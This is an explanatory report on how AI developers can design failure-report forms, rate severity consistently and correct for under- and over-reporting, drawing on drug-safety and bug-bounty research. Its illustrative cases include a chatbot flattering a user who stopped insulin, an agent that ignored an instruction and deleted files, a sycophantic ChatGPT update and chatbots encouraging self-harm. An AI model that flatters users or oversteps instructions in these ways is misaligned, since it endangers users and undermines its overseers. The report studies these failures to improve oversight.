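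It is hard to tell whether similar failures have the same cause. Several crashes may involve the same model of car, for example, but the reports often lack the technical details needed to tell. An AI developer can judge this more easily because it can compare transcripts.

An incident may harm society without identifiable harm to any individual. In one case, YouTube reportedly recommended more content about election fraud to people who already doubted the result. It is not clear that any particular viewer was harmed, so an incident like this belongs in the separate field for harm to society.

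The last problem is missing facts. The company knows some that the editors can't get, such as which version of a model was running. Others are lost for good, or concern what would have happened without the AI system. If the user in Report C stopped the medication, nobody can be sure they would have kept taking it if the chatbot had disagreed.

One of the database's classification schemes is a good model for severity labels. Annotators mark each entry as "known" or "potential" and record the supporting text and their reasoning. Later editors can upgrade or downgrade an entry when they learn more.

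Paeth and colleagues conclude that better definitions, examples and procedures can reduce variation between annotators but not remove it. They attribute part of the remaining variation to annotators' different cultural and personal experiences. They give no figures for how much the improvements helped.

### Training, calibration and drift

Kurasaki's coders learned the definitions and then practised on the same passages from five interviews until their agreement reached 0.70. Their agreement averaged 0.90 on the test pages. Training may not explain all of that agreement, because two of the three coders had helped to develop the codebook and the third had checked the transcripts. Kurasaki also counted a match when coders had marked the same theme within five lines of the chosen line. New employees with only the written codebook might have agreed much less.

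*Inter Coder Agreement in Qualitative Coding* distinguishes internal reliability, which is agreement within the team that developed a codebook, from external reliability, which is the ability of outsiders to reproduce the coding. A developer with raters on several shifts, or with a contractor in another country, needs external reliability. The best way to test it is to give the codebook to people who have never spoken to the people who wrote it and see whether their labels match.

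Training should include discussion of cases on which raters disagree, like the discussions among the hospital pharmacists described earlier. Afterwards, regular calibration sessions can keep ratings consistent. Each person labels the same ten or twenty reports before the meeting, so that nobody can adjust an answer to fit a senior colleague's. The group then discusses the reports that received different labels and adds its decisions to the log.

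These sessions are meant to prevent drift, in which raters gradually start to apply the rules differently as time passes after their training. Drift is easy to detect when raters change in different ways, because their agreement falls, but harder when they all change in the same way. After a widely reported suicide, for example, every rater might start to rate harm to distressed users as more serious. Agreement would stay high, and more reports would be rated severe even if the product had not become more dangerous.

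To check whether a rise in severity ratings comes from a change in how raters judge reports, staff can mix old reports with settled labels into the queue without identifying them, and swap in different ones before raters learn to recognise them. If raters now rate the old reports above their settled labels, at least part of the rise comes from the raters.

Tiredness can also change how people rate. Conry-Murray and colleagues note that some researchers alternate coding with other work, and that people who code traumatic material may need planned breaks. Raters who read reports about self-harm all day surely need them too.

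### Relabelling after a revision

When the codebook changes, old and new labels become hard to compare. Relabelling every report would fix this but is rarely practical. Staff should relabel all open reports, because those labels still affect what happens next. For closed reports, they can use the stored quotations and component answers to find the ones whose labels may need to change. For example, if the threshold for "severe" moves from harm lasting a year to harm lasting six months, only old reports of harm lasting between six and twelve months need a new label.

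When a codebook change is too subtle for a search to find the affected reports, staff can estimate how many ratings would change by re-rating a random sample. Suppose the archive has 6,000 reports rated moderate, and raters apply the new version to 300 of them. If 15 become severe, about 300 of the 6,000 would, with a 95% interval of roughly 180 to 490. Staff can use this estimate to adjust a chart of severe reports over time, but they still won't know which unsampled reports would change. They should keep the old labels alongside the new ones, because past decisions were based on the old labels.

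The raters should apply both versions to the sample without seeing the original labels. Otherwise, drift in how raters judge severity since the original rating could be mistaken for an effect of the new wording.

### Do consensus meetings help?

A consensus meeting produces agreement on the reports that raters discuss, because that is its purpose. It improves reliability only if raters then agree more on reports they haven't discussed. The studies above don't show whether this happens. The study of hospital pharmacists had no comparison group, and Ranganathan and colleagues held discussions and revised their rules at the same time, so any benefit could have come from either.

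Discussion can help by revealing that two raters understand "life-saving treatment" differently, which neither might have noticed alone. But it can also hide disagreement, because the most senior person may win the argument or raters may settle on a convention that they never write down. Conry-Murray and colleagues point out that coders who agree with each other more than with an expert may share a misconception.

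A developer could run a small trial to find out whether agreement improved because of the revised codebook or the meeting. Half the raters attend the meeting and the other half receive only the revised codebook. All of them then label the same new reports independently. If raters agree as well across the two groups as within them, and better than before, the revised text accounts for most of the improvement. If those who attended agree with one another but not with the rest, they have probably learned a rule that is missing from the codebook, and someone should ask them what it is.

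## What should the form ask, and who should set the severity?

Raters following a codebook answer "unknown" when a report lacks the facts they need, and how often that happens depends largely on the form. A longer form can collect more facts, but more users may give up before finishing it. Longpre and colleagues faced this trade-off when they designed FLARE-AI, their proposed shared reporting system, and began by comparing 12 existing systems.

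### Twelve existing forms

The shortest of the twelve forms, OpenAI's bounty form, had 7 fields. The longest, the US non-profit MITRE's form for attacks against AI systems, had 53. The number of required fields ranged from 4 to 20. Only three forms let people report anonymously.

Longer forms did not always collect more kinds of information. Longpre and colleagues counted the kinds each form collects, such as the harm done or the steps to reproduce the flaw. OpenAI's bounty form covers 11 kinds with 7 fields, while its *Report Content* form covers 8 kinds with 12 to 15 fields. MITRE's form covers 19 kinds with 53 fields, while the OECD's framework covers 21 kinds with 29 fields.

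Most of the forms collect only the name of the model or leave other details to an open text box. Developers told Longpre and colleagues that this isn't enough. Claude, for example, comes in several families, versions and modes, and people reach it through a website, a programming interface or other companies' products. To fix a flaw, a developer needs to know which of these the person used.

Nobody seems to have measured how many people abandon forms for reporting AI failures. But suppose 5% of the remaining users give up at each required question. A form with 6 required questions would keep 74% of the people who start it, and a form with 20 would keep 36%. So it makes sense to require few answers and to avoid asking for anything the developer's systems can record.

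### How FLARE-AI works

Between June and August 2025, Longpre and colleagues consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations, including nine people at AI developers. Those who file reports wanted a short form, while those who receive them wanted detail. Some security researchers tried early versions of the form by reporting real flaws they had found.

The resulting form opens with three yes-or-no questions:

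1. Has the flaw already caused harm, for example to people, rights, property or infrastructure?
2. Could someone with bad intent use the flaw?
3. Does the report involve child sexual abuse material, real or synthetic?

The first two answers determine which questions appear next, so people are asked about attackers only when an attack is plausible. These answers also sort reports into types, such as incidents and hazards. Report B would count as an incident because the customer lost access to the files for a day. The user in Report C, who thinks the problem is the chatbot's tone, would probably answer "no" to the first question despite having stopped taking insulin the day before.

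FLARE-AI requires six fields: an identifier for the reporter, the AI system, the type of flaw, a description, the kinds of impact and the time. Contact details are optional, and severity is not a required field. Reporters who want to say more can fill in up to 30 fields.

Three of the changes made after the consultation affect severity. One replaced the first draft's single severity scale with separate questions about individual and societal harm, as the academic researchers had wanted. Experts may be able to answer both, but the user in Report C doesn't know how many other people the chatbot flatters. A developer can count them, so a developer's form should ask users only about the people they know were affected and leave the societal rating to its staff.

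Longpre and colleagues also moved the question about impact ahead of the description, to guide what people write. Someone who has just ticked "physical harm" is probably more likely to name the medicine. But the order could also lead people to describe harms they would not otherwise have claimed. Whether fixed choices or free text reveal more dangerous behaviour is a separate question.

The third change added an "unknown" option for people who didn't know which model they had used. The first draft had required them to pick one. The security researchers who asked for the option warned that the design should not make it too tempting. Questions about harm need the same option, because "I don't know whether anyone was hurt" gives a rater more information than a blank does.

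The paper reports no measurements of whether FLARE-AI leads to more reports or faster triage, and leaves both questions to future work. At its public launch in July 2026, FLARE-AI was still a demonstration that delivered reports to only a few organisations, according to *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* (Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre, 2026). Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms* describes one working connection, to a platform where security experts review each report and contact the affected companies if necessary. Nobody appears to have published results since. The case for FLARE-AI's design therefore rests on the judgement of the people consulted, few of whom were ordinary chatbot users.

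### What happens when reporters set the severity

The simplest way to get a severity label is to ask the person who reports the failure. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, has long done this on Bugzilla, its public bug tracker. Croft, Babar and Li (2021), in *An Investigation into Inconsistency of Software Vulnerability Severity across Data Sources*, studied 2,455 reports of Firefox security bugs from a ten-year period. The first reporter had set the severity in more than 97% of them. Croft and colleagues compared these ratings with those Mozilla's security team later published.

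The reporters rated 74% of the bugs lower than the security team did. In the five most common categories, which covered 1,943 bugs, the two ratings matched only 20% of the time. The match rate was lowest, at about 15%, for bugs in how the browser handles memory and other resources. The reporters' ratings mattered because 94% of the bugs received a priority before the security team assessed them, and bugs with differing ratings tended to get a lower priority.

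Reporters with older accounts, and those who had submitted more fixes, were less likely to match the security team's severity ratings. Croft and colleagues suggest that experienced reporters may be busier or less cautious, or may know a lot about software without knowing much about security.

Another explanation is that the reporters and the security team were answering different questions. Bugzilla's scale covers all bugs and depends mainly on how badly a bug disrupts the browser and whether there is a workaround. A security hole can leave every feature working until an attacker finds it, so a reporter who followed Bugzilla's definitions might correctly choose "normal" for a bug that the security team would call "critical". Experienced reporters may simply have known those definitions better. If this explanation is right, the 74% overstates how often people misjudged the danger.

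The study also can't show how often reporters exaggerate, because it includes only bugs that Mozilla confirmed and announced as security problems. False alarms that someone had marked "critical" are not in the data.

Bug bounty reporters sometimes overstate severity. Ayala, Ngo and Garcia (2024), in *A Deep Dive Into How Open-Source Project Maintainers Review and Resolve Bug...*, surveyed and interviewed maintainers of open-source software. Of the 17 they interviewed, 11 had received reports that overstated the severity, while 6 said that reporters usually got it right or nearly right. Seven mentioned attacks that would work only if the attacker already had administrator privileges. In the survey of 90 maintainers, overstated severity ranked fourth among 12 challenges.

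The maintainers are not neutral judges either. Most of those interviewed had no security background, and seven brought up "software ego", an attachment to one's own project that can make criticism hard to accept, so some of the ratings that maintainers considered inflated may have been right.

Money probably explains part of the difference between the two studies, since a higher rating can earn a bounty hunter a larger payment. Incentives also distort what people report, as the next section discusses. For form design, it matters more that reporters erred in both directions, so a developer can't correct their ratings by moving them all up or down a level.

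AI has made it easier to write a convincing report about a minor or nonexistent problem. Stenberg (2026), in *High volume AI vulnerability reports*, describes the effect on curl, a data transfer tool with billions of installations. Stenberg, who leads the project, ended its bug bounty in February 2026 after a flood of AI-written reports about flaws that didn't exist. The later reports are much better and often identify real bugs, but Stenberg calls them "often wrong about security" because many of the bugs are not vulnerabilities. Some maintainers have stopped accepting AI-generated security reports, according to Otto (2026), in *Before you file that AI bug report, OpenAI has some advice*.

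Severity scores can be just as unreliable. Constantin (2026) reports in *AI slop is flooding the CVE pipeline with fake flaws* that the software company JFrog examined 55 listed vulnerabilities from one online repository and found that AI had invented 54 of them, including one with the maximum severity score of 10. Chatbot users can also have AI write their complaints, so raters should not take polished writing as a sign that a report is accurate or serious.

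### Three ways to divide the work

A developer could let users set the severity, ask users for facts and have staff set it, or store separate ratings from users and staff. Nobody seems to have compared these arrangements on AI failure reports.

Letting users set the severity is quick and free, which appeals to a company that may get a million reports a week. But users don't know the codebook, and the Firefox bugs show that a first label can determine a report's priority before an expert looks at it. The user in Report C would probably choose the lowest level, and a rater might never open the transcript.

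Factual questions make better use of what each side knows. The customer in Report B knows how long it took to get the files back, and a trained rater knows where minor ends and moderate begins on the scale. However, questions alone won't stop exaggeration. One maintainer told Ayala and colleagues that bounty hunters would "just check off all the maximums", which suggests they were inflating the separate parts of a score as well as the total. It is harder to exaggerate when answering "What treatment did the person need?" than when answering "How high was the impact?", and staff can check some answers against the transcript.

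The third arrangement adds one optional question for the user: "How bad was this, or how bad could it have been?" The answers should be the scale's five levels in plain words, so that the user's rating can be compared with the staff's. Staff should rate the report before they see the user's answer, so that it doesn't sway them. In the examples below, the users' ratings are invented and the staff ratings come from the sample scale above.

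| Report | User's rating | Staff rating, actual and potential | What the gap may mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: wrong dose | Moderate | Negligible; severe | The user doesn't realise how dangerous the dose was |
| B: deleted files | Severe | Minor; moderate | The user left out a loss, or is angry that the agent ignored an instruction |
| C: stopped medication | Negligible | Unknown; critical | The user may be in danger without knowing it |

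The gap in Report C is the most urgent, because someone who may have stopped taking insulin thinks nothing serious has happened. A company that kept only the staff rating would know the report was serious but not that the user was unaware of the danger. The gap in Report B is a reason to ask the customer one more question before closing the case.

The second arrangement is the best basis for the label, and collecting the user's rating as well takes little extra effort. Mozilla's records contain both ratings because the security team adds its own to the bug report without erasing the first, and Croft and colleagues needed both for their study. Seven of the maintainers also valued being able to comment on or change a reporter's severity. A developer that lets staff change a user's rating should store the change as a second rating and keep the original.

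### A sample list of questions

The questions below collect what a rater needs to apply the sample scale. They are an illustration that nobody has tested on users.

| What the rater needs to know | Question for the user | How to answer |
|---|---|---|
| Type of harm | Did this cause any of these problems? | Injury or illness; distress; lost money, data or work; something else; nothing so far; I don't know |
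| What happened | What did the AI do, and what happened next? | Free text |
| Whether anyone relied on it | Did anyone act on what the AI said? | Yes; not yet; no; it acted by itself; I don't know |
| Who was affected | Who did this affect? | Me; someone else; several people; nobody so far; I don't know |
| What people did in response | What has anyone done to prevent or fix the problem? | Saw a doctor or other professional; restored a backup; something else; nothing yet; I don't know |
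| Whether it is still going on | Is this still causing problems? | Yes; no; I don't know |
| How long the harm lasts | How long did it take, or might it take, to recover or put things right? | Up to an hour; a day; a week; a year; longer; I don't know |
| Transcript | May our staff read this conversation to investigate your report? | All of it; only the part I choose; no |
| Model version | None, if the system can record it. Otherwise: Which app or website were you using, and when? | Automatic, or free text |
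| Whether staff can follow up | May we contact you about this report? | Yes; no |

Only the first two questions should be compulsory. The form would show the remaining questions to anyone who reports a problem or answers "I don't know" to the first question, and to anyone who says that someone acted on the AI's advice. Everybody therefore has to see the question about advice, though they can skip it. A user who only wants to complain about a badly written poem could finish in two taps and a sentence.

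The question about acting on the AI's advice serves the same purpose as "Did the error reach the patient?" in reports of medication errors. The user in Report A would answer "no" and could explain that a pharmacist had caught the mistake. The user in Report C might answer "yes" even after ticking "nothing so far", and a rater who sees that combination should read the transcript. The answer also shows whether a user has stopped taking a medicine or is still considering it, which the transcript alone might not reveal.

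The time limits match boundaries on the sample scale, so a rater can often go straight from the answer to a level. The answer about what people did in response shows what kept the harm from getting worse, and the rater judges the potential harm by imagining what would have happened without it. In Report B, that was the backup. The rater still has to find out how much work the files contained, and may have to ask.

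The list leaves out questions that most users can't answer. Academic researchers told Longpre and colleagues that few reporters could know whether training data or hidden instructions had caused a flaw, so a form for ordinary users should not ask about either cause.

Several maintainers also said the best bounty reports include a working demonstration of the flaw. Chatbot users can't be expected to provide one, and a chatbot may answer the same prompt differently the next time. The exact conversation is the closest substitute, which is another reason to ask for it.

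### Permission to read the conversation

A feedback button that attaches the transcript automatically is convenient for raters, but the user may not realise how much they are sending. A conversation about a wrong dose could also include a child's diagnosis or a friend's name. Before the user agrees, the form should show what it will attach, who will read it, and how long the company will keep it.

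The form should ask separately for permission to read the conversation, share it with outsiders and contact the user. A user may be willing to let the developer's staff read about an overdose but not want the story in a public database. FLARE-AI similarly lets reporters create and download a report without storing it on FLARE-AI's servers, then choose who receives it. Its designers planned to give developers the full technical details and incident databases only public information.

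Letting users share only part of a conversation protects privacy but can hide facts that determine severity. If the user in Report C shared only the chatbot's last flattering reply, the rater might never learn about the medication. The form could explain that earlier messages often help, and let users black out names instead of removing whole messages. If a user refuses to share anything, staff should still rate the report from the user's answers, because a refusal is not evidence that the harm was minor, and they should mark the rating as low-confidence.

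With permission, staff do better to open the stored conversation through a link than to rely on pasted text. The stored version shows which model was running and is much harder to fake than a screenshot. Several developers asked Longpre and colleagues for a way to create such links automatically. Users who report through a web form or another company's app may have only a copy, so the rater should note which kind of evidence they saw.

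### Illegal material

Some evidence is illegal to possess or send, even to report it. The main example is child sexual abuse material, which image generators can produce. Of the 12 systems that Longpre and colleagues compared, only the AI Incident Database gave reporters guidance about it, although Google's bounty programme directs researchers to a separate form for illegal content.

FLARE-AI asks about such material at the start and, if a report involves it, stops the normal submission and directs the reporter to specialised authorities. Child safety experts pointed out that people might file these cases under "harms to children" or "human rights" instead of a sexual category, so the warning now appears for all three categories. Developers also wanted the form to make reporters confirm, just before submitting, that they have attached nothing illegal.

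If a form turns the reporter away, the developer may not learn that its model has a problem. The child safety experts suggested sending the evidence to a body such as the US National Center for Missing & Exploited Children or Britain's Internet Watch Foundation, which handles it under strict rules. The developer would get a separate report containing only the name of the model and the fact that someone has raised this concern, with no images, prompts or detailed description. Some experts would remove the free-text box from that report, because a description can itself be illegal.

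A developer's own feedback button may attach the conversation before the user has answered any questions, so the form has to ask about illegal material first. A "yes" should stop the form from copying anything into the ordinary queue and send the case directly to a small team with legal advice and specialist training. Ordinary raters should not open the material to choose between "severe" and "critical", since the report needs urgent specialist attention either way.

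## Which failures go unreported, and which are over-reported?

Even the best form misses the failures of people who never open it, and these may differ from the failures that other people report. This causes reporting bias, a systematic difference between the failures people report and the failures that occur. Researchers have studied it most closely in drug safety, where the median estimate is that 94% of harmful reactions go unreported. But a few television stories have multiplied reports about one drug by thirteen. A developer therefore can't tell from the number of reports how common a failure is, or even whether it is becoming more common.

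### Five steps from a failure to a report

To report a failure, a user has to notice that something happened, judge that it was wrong, connect it to the AI, find somewhere to report it and decide that reporting is worth the effort. Losses at these steps compound. If 60% of failures got through each of the five steps, only about 8% would be reported.

The first step removes mistakes that look right, such as a wrong dose that no pharmacist checks. It also removes failures that leave the user too badly harmed to report them. If the user in Report A had taken the dose and lost consciousness, a relative or doctor would have had to file the report, and they might not have known that a chatbot had suggested the dose. A feedback button could therefore collect many near misses but almost no overdoses.

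People also don't report harm they welcome. The user in Report C found the chatbot's agreement annoying, but someone who enjoyed it might have stopped the medication and pressed thumbs-up. Such ratings contributed to an excessively flattering ChatGPT update in April 2025. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025) measured the toxicity of users' messages in two collections of chatbot conversations and found it slightly higher where users responded positively. Toxic language is only a rough sign of harm, but we would expect this result if some people ask for abusive material and are pleased to get it.

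The link to the AI is easy to miss when harm comes late or has other possible causes. A user whose health declines after months of bad dietary advice may blame age. Third parties often know even less, and a rejected job applicant may never learn that software ranked the applications. The Baltimore student whose bag of chips set off a weapons detector soon knew that something had gone wrong, but was not the detector's user and had no feedback button for reporting the error.

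Users may not find a suitable button either. In *Designing the Future of User Feedback for Generative AI*, Frik, Bernd and colleagues (2026) inspected 40 popular products and found that 8 had no way to give feedback on their AI features. Where a form offered fixed options, they always covered quality problems such as inaccuracy, but only sometimes harm, bias or offensive content. The researchers also asked 13 eBay users to report imaginary problems through a prototype. Participants reporting an unhelpful answer readily chose the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. Some of those reporting a more serious harm skipped these buttons, especially if they took them for a simple vote, and looked for a menu or customer support. Others wanted to tell the chatbot itself. The sample is too small to show how common this is, but if many users behave this way, thumbs ratings will disproportionately miss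 serious harms.

Even people who know the rating button well seldom press it. Nam, Salawa and Chandra (2025), in *Reading Between the Lines*, studied 372 software developers who used a coding assistant inside Google. Over nine weeks and about 36,000 turns of conversation, the developers rated 0.6% of turns and 2% of conversations. A language model classed about 7% of turns as negative in tone, so negative turns were more than ten times as common as rated ones. Human checkers agreed with 85% of the negative labels they examined. Like ratings, this method misses errors that the user doesn't notice.

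*Factors associated with underreporting of adverse drug reactions by patients* (Costa, Abeijon and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 13 studies of why patients don't report adverse drug reactions. The most common reason was ignorance, such as not recognising a reaction or not knowing that patients could report one. Some patients believed that only safe drugs reach the market, or that serious reactions are well documented before a drug is sold. Chatbot users may similarly assume that the company reads their conversations and already knows about any failures.

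People who report failures differ systematically from other users. In all three studies in Costa's review that linked education to reporting, more educated people were more likely to report. A survey of ChatGPT users in *Constraining Participation* (2024) suggests that feedback features may appeal more to frequent users and to people who know about AI. ChatGPT's interface also didn't let people change their feedback, which is a problem for anyone who later learns that the advice was wrong.

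### Do people report serious reactions more fully?

The 94% estimate comes from *Under-reporting of adverse drug reactions* (Hazell and Shakir, 2006), which reviewed 37 studies from 12 countries. These studies compared the reactions found by intensive monitoring with those that reached a reporting system. In the middle half of the studies, between 82% and 98% of reactions went unreported.

In general practice, a median of 95% of all drug reactions went unreported, compared with 80% of serious or severe ones. By those figures, a serious reaction was about four times as likely to be reported as the average reaction, so reports overstate the proportion of reactions that are serious. If one reaction in ten were serious, serious reactions would make up 40% of reports. In hospitals, however, a median of 95% of serious reactions went unreported.

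Even drug reactions that are hard to overlook go unreported. *Adverse drug reaction management in hospital settings* cites a Canadian study of toxic epidermal necrolysis, a life-threatening condition in which the skin comes away. Only 4% of the 674 cases were reported to the national monitoring programme. In a study at one Australian centre, staff had filed reports for 72% of patients with severe skin reactions, so reporting rates can vary widely even for severe reactions.

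Deaths may be under-reported less than other outcomes. *Comparison of hospital episodes with 'drug‐induced' disorders* (Barrow, Waller and Wise, 2006) checked British reports of 20 types of drug reaction against hospital records, and under-reporting appeared smaller for fatal reactions. But the number of reports ranged from 7% to 168% of the number in hospital records, depending on the type of fatal reaction. A figure above 100% means that the hospital records missed cases too, or that the two sources counted different things.

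AI developers may be less likely to hear about a chatbot failure that kills or incapacitates the user than about one that merely annoys, because the user is often the only person who saw the conversation. Adverse drug reactions are different because a doctor can report one that killed the patient. Most reports of these reactions come from health professionals, and Costa and colleagues put the patients' share at 9% in 2014.

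Reporting rates can be much higher than this. Wei and Heim cite an estimate that 91% of collisions between wildlife and commercial aircraft reach the US aviation regulator's reporting systems. A bird strike is usually easier to notice than bad advice, its cause is rarely in doubt, and people in several jobs can report it.

### What patients saw and staff missed

*Getting the whole story* (Van Dael, Gillespie et al., 2021) matched five years of patient complaints at a large London hospital with the staff's own incident reports. Only 446 events appeared in both. They came from 7.6% of the 5,265 complaints and made up 0.6% of the 81,077 staff reports. The 0.6% could have been no higher than about 6.5% even if every complaint had matched one staff report. The 7.6% is low partly because people also complain about rudeness and delays, which staff may not consider safety incidents. But for another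 363 complaints, staff had reported a different event in the same patient's care during the same period.

Around the shared events, patients described 582 problems that staff had not reported, while staff reported 127 that patients had not. Patients mentioned missed scans and ignored warnings, and said 23.5% of their additional problems led to moderate harm or worse. Staff tended to record medication errors, diagnostic problems and pressure sores, and said fewer than 1% of theirs caused that much harm. The comparison favours patients because the researchers looked only at the period each complaint covered. The researchers also didn't try to establish whose account was correct.

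Patients described greater harm than staff did in 60% of the shared events. Of the 78 events that patients said had caused major harm or death, staff had rated 69% as a near miss, no harm or low harm. Some ratings differed because patients wrote later and knew the long-term consequences, and others because staff did not blame the hospital for the outcome.

A developer's automated monitoring has some of the same strengths and weaknesses as the hospital's staff reports. It can detect a wrong dose that the user overlooks, but not what the user does after closing the chat, which only the user or someone close to them can report.

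### Surges after publicity

In 2017 New Zealand switched 45,000 patients to a different generic version of the antidepressant venlafaxine. *The Effect of Television and Print News Stories on the Nocebo Responding* (MacKrill, Gamble and Petrie, 2020) tracked the reports of adverse reactions that followed. There were 6 a month before any news coverage, about 26 a month around the time of three newspaper and online stories, and 79 a month while a television channel ran four items. Reports of suicidal thoughts, which the television items mentioned, rose from 0.4 to 24 a month, and reports of dizziness, which they didn't mention, rose from 0.2 to 7.

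MacKrill and colleagues attribute the surge to the nocebo effect, in which people who expect a drug to harm them develop symptoms or blame the drug for common ones. But the counts would look much the same if people were reporting real reactions they had previously kept to themselves. Dew et al. argue that this explains an earlier surge in New Zealand, which involved a thyroid drug whose new formulation experts had judged equivalent to the old one. Since most reactions normally go unreported, they think the publicity improved detection. Both effects could have contributed. AI developers have a better chance of telling them apart, because they can often check the transcripts for the behaviour people report.

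A surge of reports about one product can also crowd out other reports. According to *Monitoring Adverse Drug Events in Web Forums*, patients in France reported about 32,000 adverse effects in 2017, or 42% of the year's total, and most concerned a new formulation of the thyroid drug Levothyrox. At the reporting centre in Nice, Levothyrox accounted for 1,372 of the 1,544 patient reports that researchers reviewed.

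Official warnings may have less effect on reporting than television. Hoffman, Demakas and colleagues (2014), in *Stimulated Reporting*, studied 100 drugs about which the US Food and Drug Administration had issued alerts. For 43 of the drugs, they could compare the change in reports after the real alert with the change after a sham date five quarters earlier. Reports rose by at least 50% in the two quarters after 7 of the real alerts and after 7 of the sham dates. The sham date is an imperfect control because reports may already have been rising in the run-up to the real alert. Four of the five researchers also worked for a company that analyses such reports. Still, the result is a reason to check before attributing a rise in reports to publicity.

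### What public databases over-represent

Public incident databases lose failures at two further steps, because someone has to publish a story and someone else has to submit it. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) reports that 123 named contributors sent 84% of the 5,866 submissions it counted in the AI Incident Database. Most contributors the database has corresponded with submit articles they happen to come across.

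Reporting favours sudden, dramatic harm that obviously involves AI and happens to English speakers who can attract attention. A chatbot's shocking reply that goes viral in the United States is likely to be recorded. Mengesha and colleagues contrast this with a credit-scoring model in a non-English-speaking country that penalises people in certain postcodes. Nobody can afford to pursue the case, no journalist covers it, and the lender eventually replaces the model without anyone identifying the problem.

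Databases can also count one event more than once. The OECD's incident monitor groups news articles within a four-day window, so it may record a later article about the same event as a new incident.

Payment skews reports in another way. Because Anthropic's public bounty excludes hallucinations, bounty hunters have little reason to look for wrong doses.

### Separating exposure from harm

Mengesha and colleagues argue that a count of incidents mixes up three things: how readily people report, how many opportunities for harm there were (the exposure), and how often harm occurred per opportunity. The three multiply:

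reports = exposure × harm per exposure × share reported

In a case study of chatbots and self-harm, researchers tried to separate exposure from harm. They looked at conversations where US users sought support over suicidal thoughts or self-harm, and asked how often the chatbot encouraged those thoughts or failed to discourage them. They compared 2024 with 2025.

The exposure estimate starts from OpenAI's statement that about 0.15% of weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. It applies that share to the estimated number of US weekly users of all chatbots, which grew from 34 million in January 2024 to 243 million in December 2025. The harm estimate, based on OpenAI's evaluations of its own models, is that 60% of responses were undesirable until July 2025, 20% in August and September, and 8% from October.

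| | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching entries in the AI Incident Database | 2 | 12 | 6 times as many |
| Conversations seeking support (exposure) | 4 million | 12 million | 3 times as many |
| Conversations with a harmful response | 2.4 million | 4 million | 1.7 times as many |
| Harm per exposure | 60% | 33% | Down by 44% |

The database entries suggest the problem became six times worse. By the other estimates, the chance of a harmful response fell by almost half, but the number of harmful responses rose by 1.6 million because many more people used chatbots. Mengesha and colleagues call this pattern "mitigating". After allowing for uncertainty, that label had a probability of 59% in their model, compared with 32% for "unclassifiable" and 10% for "escalating" (harm per exposure rose while exposure did not fall).

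The estimated fall in harm per exposure depends entirely on OpenAI's evaluations. The researchers calculated harm by multiplying exposure by the share of undesirable responses, so dividing harm by exposure gives that share back. OpenAI had tested its models on challenging conversations, so 60% is probably too high for ordinary ones. The estimate also makes the large assumption that companion apps popular with teenagers improved as ChatGPT did. "Harm" here means a bad response, whether or not it led to an injury.

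### When reports double and failures fall

By the same formula, reports can double while a product improves. In this invented example, a developer halves the rate of dosage errors like the one in Report A, use of the chatbot grows, and a newspaper runs a story about the errors.

| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations about doses | 10 million | 16 million | × 1.6 |
| Errors per conversation | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 2,000 | × 0.5 |
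| Errors | 10,000 | 8,000 | × 0.8 |
| Share reported | 1% | 2.5% | × 2.5 |
| Reports | 100 | 200 | × 2 |

A manager who sees only the bottom row might undo the change that fixed half the errors. Dividing the reports by the number of conversations helps, but the result still rises 25%, from 10 reports per million conversations to 12.5. To see that the error rate fell, the developer also needs to know that the share of errors that users reported rose.

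### Correcting for missing reports

Developers can measure exposure far better than outsiders can, because they have the usage records that Mengesha's team had to approximate. They still have to choose the right denominator. For example, staff should divide the number of dosage errors by the number of conversations about doses. Dividing by all conversations would make the errors seem rarer whenever more people asked for unrelated things, such as poems.

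Estimating what share of failures users report requires looking for failures that nobody reported. *Underreporting and Triggering Factors for Reporting ADRs of Two Ophthalmic Drugs* (Contreras-Salinas, Baiza-Durán and colleagues, 2022) did this for two eye medicines by comparing the number of adverse reactions per 10,000 daily doses in ordinary reports with the number in a study that actively followed patients. An AI developer could similarly review a random sample of conversations, or contact random users after a few days and ask whether anything went wrong.

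Random samples must be large when failures are rare. In the example above, staff would need to review about 47,000 dosage conversations from each period to have an 80% chance of detecting that the error rate had halved. Surveys also miss people who don't answer. The largest study in Costa's review had a response rate of 6%, and a user who is in hospital because of a chatbot's advice is unlikely to fill in a questionnaire. Asking "Did our chatbot harm you?" may also encourage people to blame it for unrelated problems, much as the television items may have done with venlafaxine. A neutral question about what happened next would be less likely to do so.

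Anonymous channels may bring in people who are afraid to report, such as an employee who used a chatbot against company rules. Wei and Heim name fear of reprisal or reputational damage as a main reason why individuals stay silent, though they add that the fear persists even in anonymous systems. Staff also can't ask an anonymous reporter what happened next, and will find it harder to tell whether two reports describe the same event.

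Telling reporters what came of their reports might also encourage people to report more failures. Patients gave a lack of feedback on earlier reports as one reason for not reporting drug reactions. Some of Frik's participants doubted that anyone would read their comments or fix the problems, and several said that a thank-you message made them think the company would take their feedback seriously. Frik and colleagues didn't measure whether such messages lead to more reports. If they do, the count will rise when the developer introduces them, so staff should record the date to avoid mistaking the rise for a worse product.

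Capture-recapture estimates the number of failures that nobody caught from the overlap between two sources. Ecologists use the method to count fish: they tag some, release them, and see how many of the next catch have tags. Suppose users report 200 different failures in a month, automated monitoring finds 300, and 30 are on both lists. Monitoring caught 30 of the users' 200, or 15%. If it caught 15% of all failures, the total is 300 / 0.15 = 2,000. In general:

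total = (number on first list × number on second list) / number on both

The formula assumes that both lists cover the same kinds of failure over the same period, and that staff can match the entries correctly. It also assumes that being on one list doesn't make a failure more likely to be on the other. That last assumption would not have held at the London hospital, where patients' concerns had prompted 28% of the staff reports on shared events. If user reports had led monitoring to 10 of the 30 shared failures in the example, monitoring would have found only 290 failures on its own, 20 of which users had also reported. The estimate would then rise to 2,900.

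Differences in severity cause a similar error. Staff reports that matched a complaint were 5.8 times as likely as other staff reports to be classed as a Serious Incident, which suggests that severe events tend to appear on both lists. This increases the overlap and makes the estimated total too low. Staff can make a separate estimate for each severity level, but this may leave only two or three matches among the severe cases, so one more or fewer would change the estimate a lot. The method also can't count failures that neither source can detect, such as harmful advice that monitoring doesn't recognise and the user is happy to follow.

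## Do fixed fields or free text find rare dangerous behaviour better?

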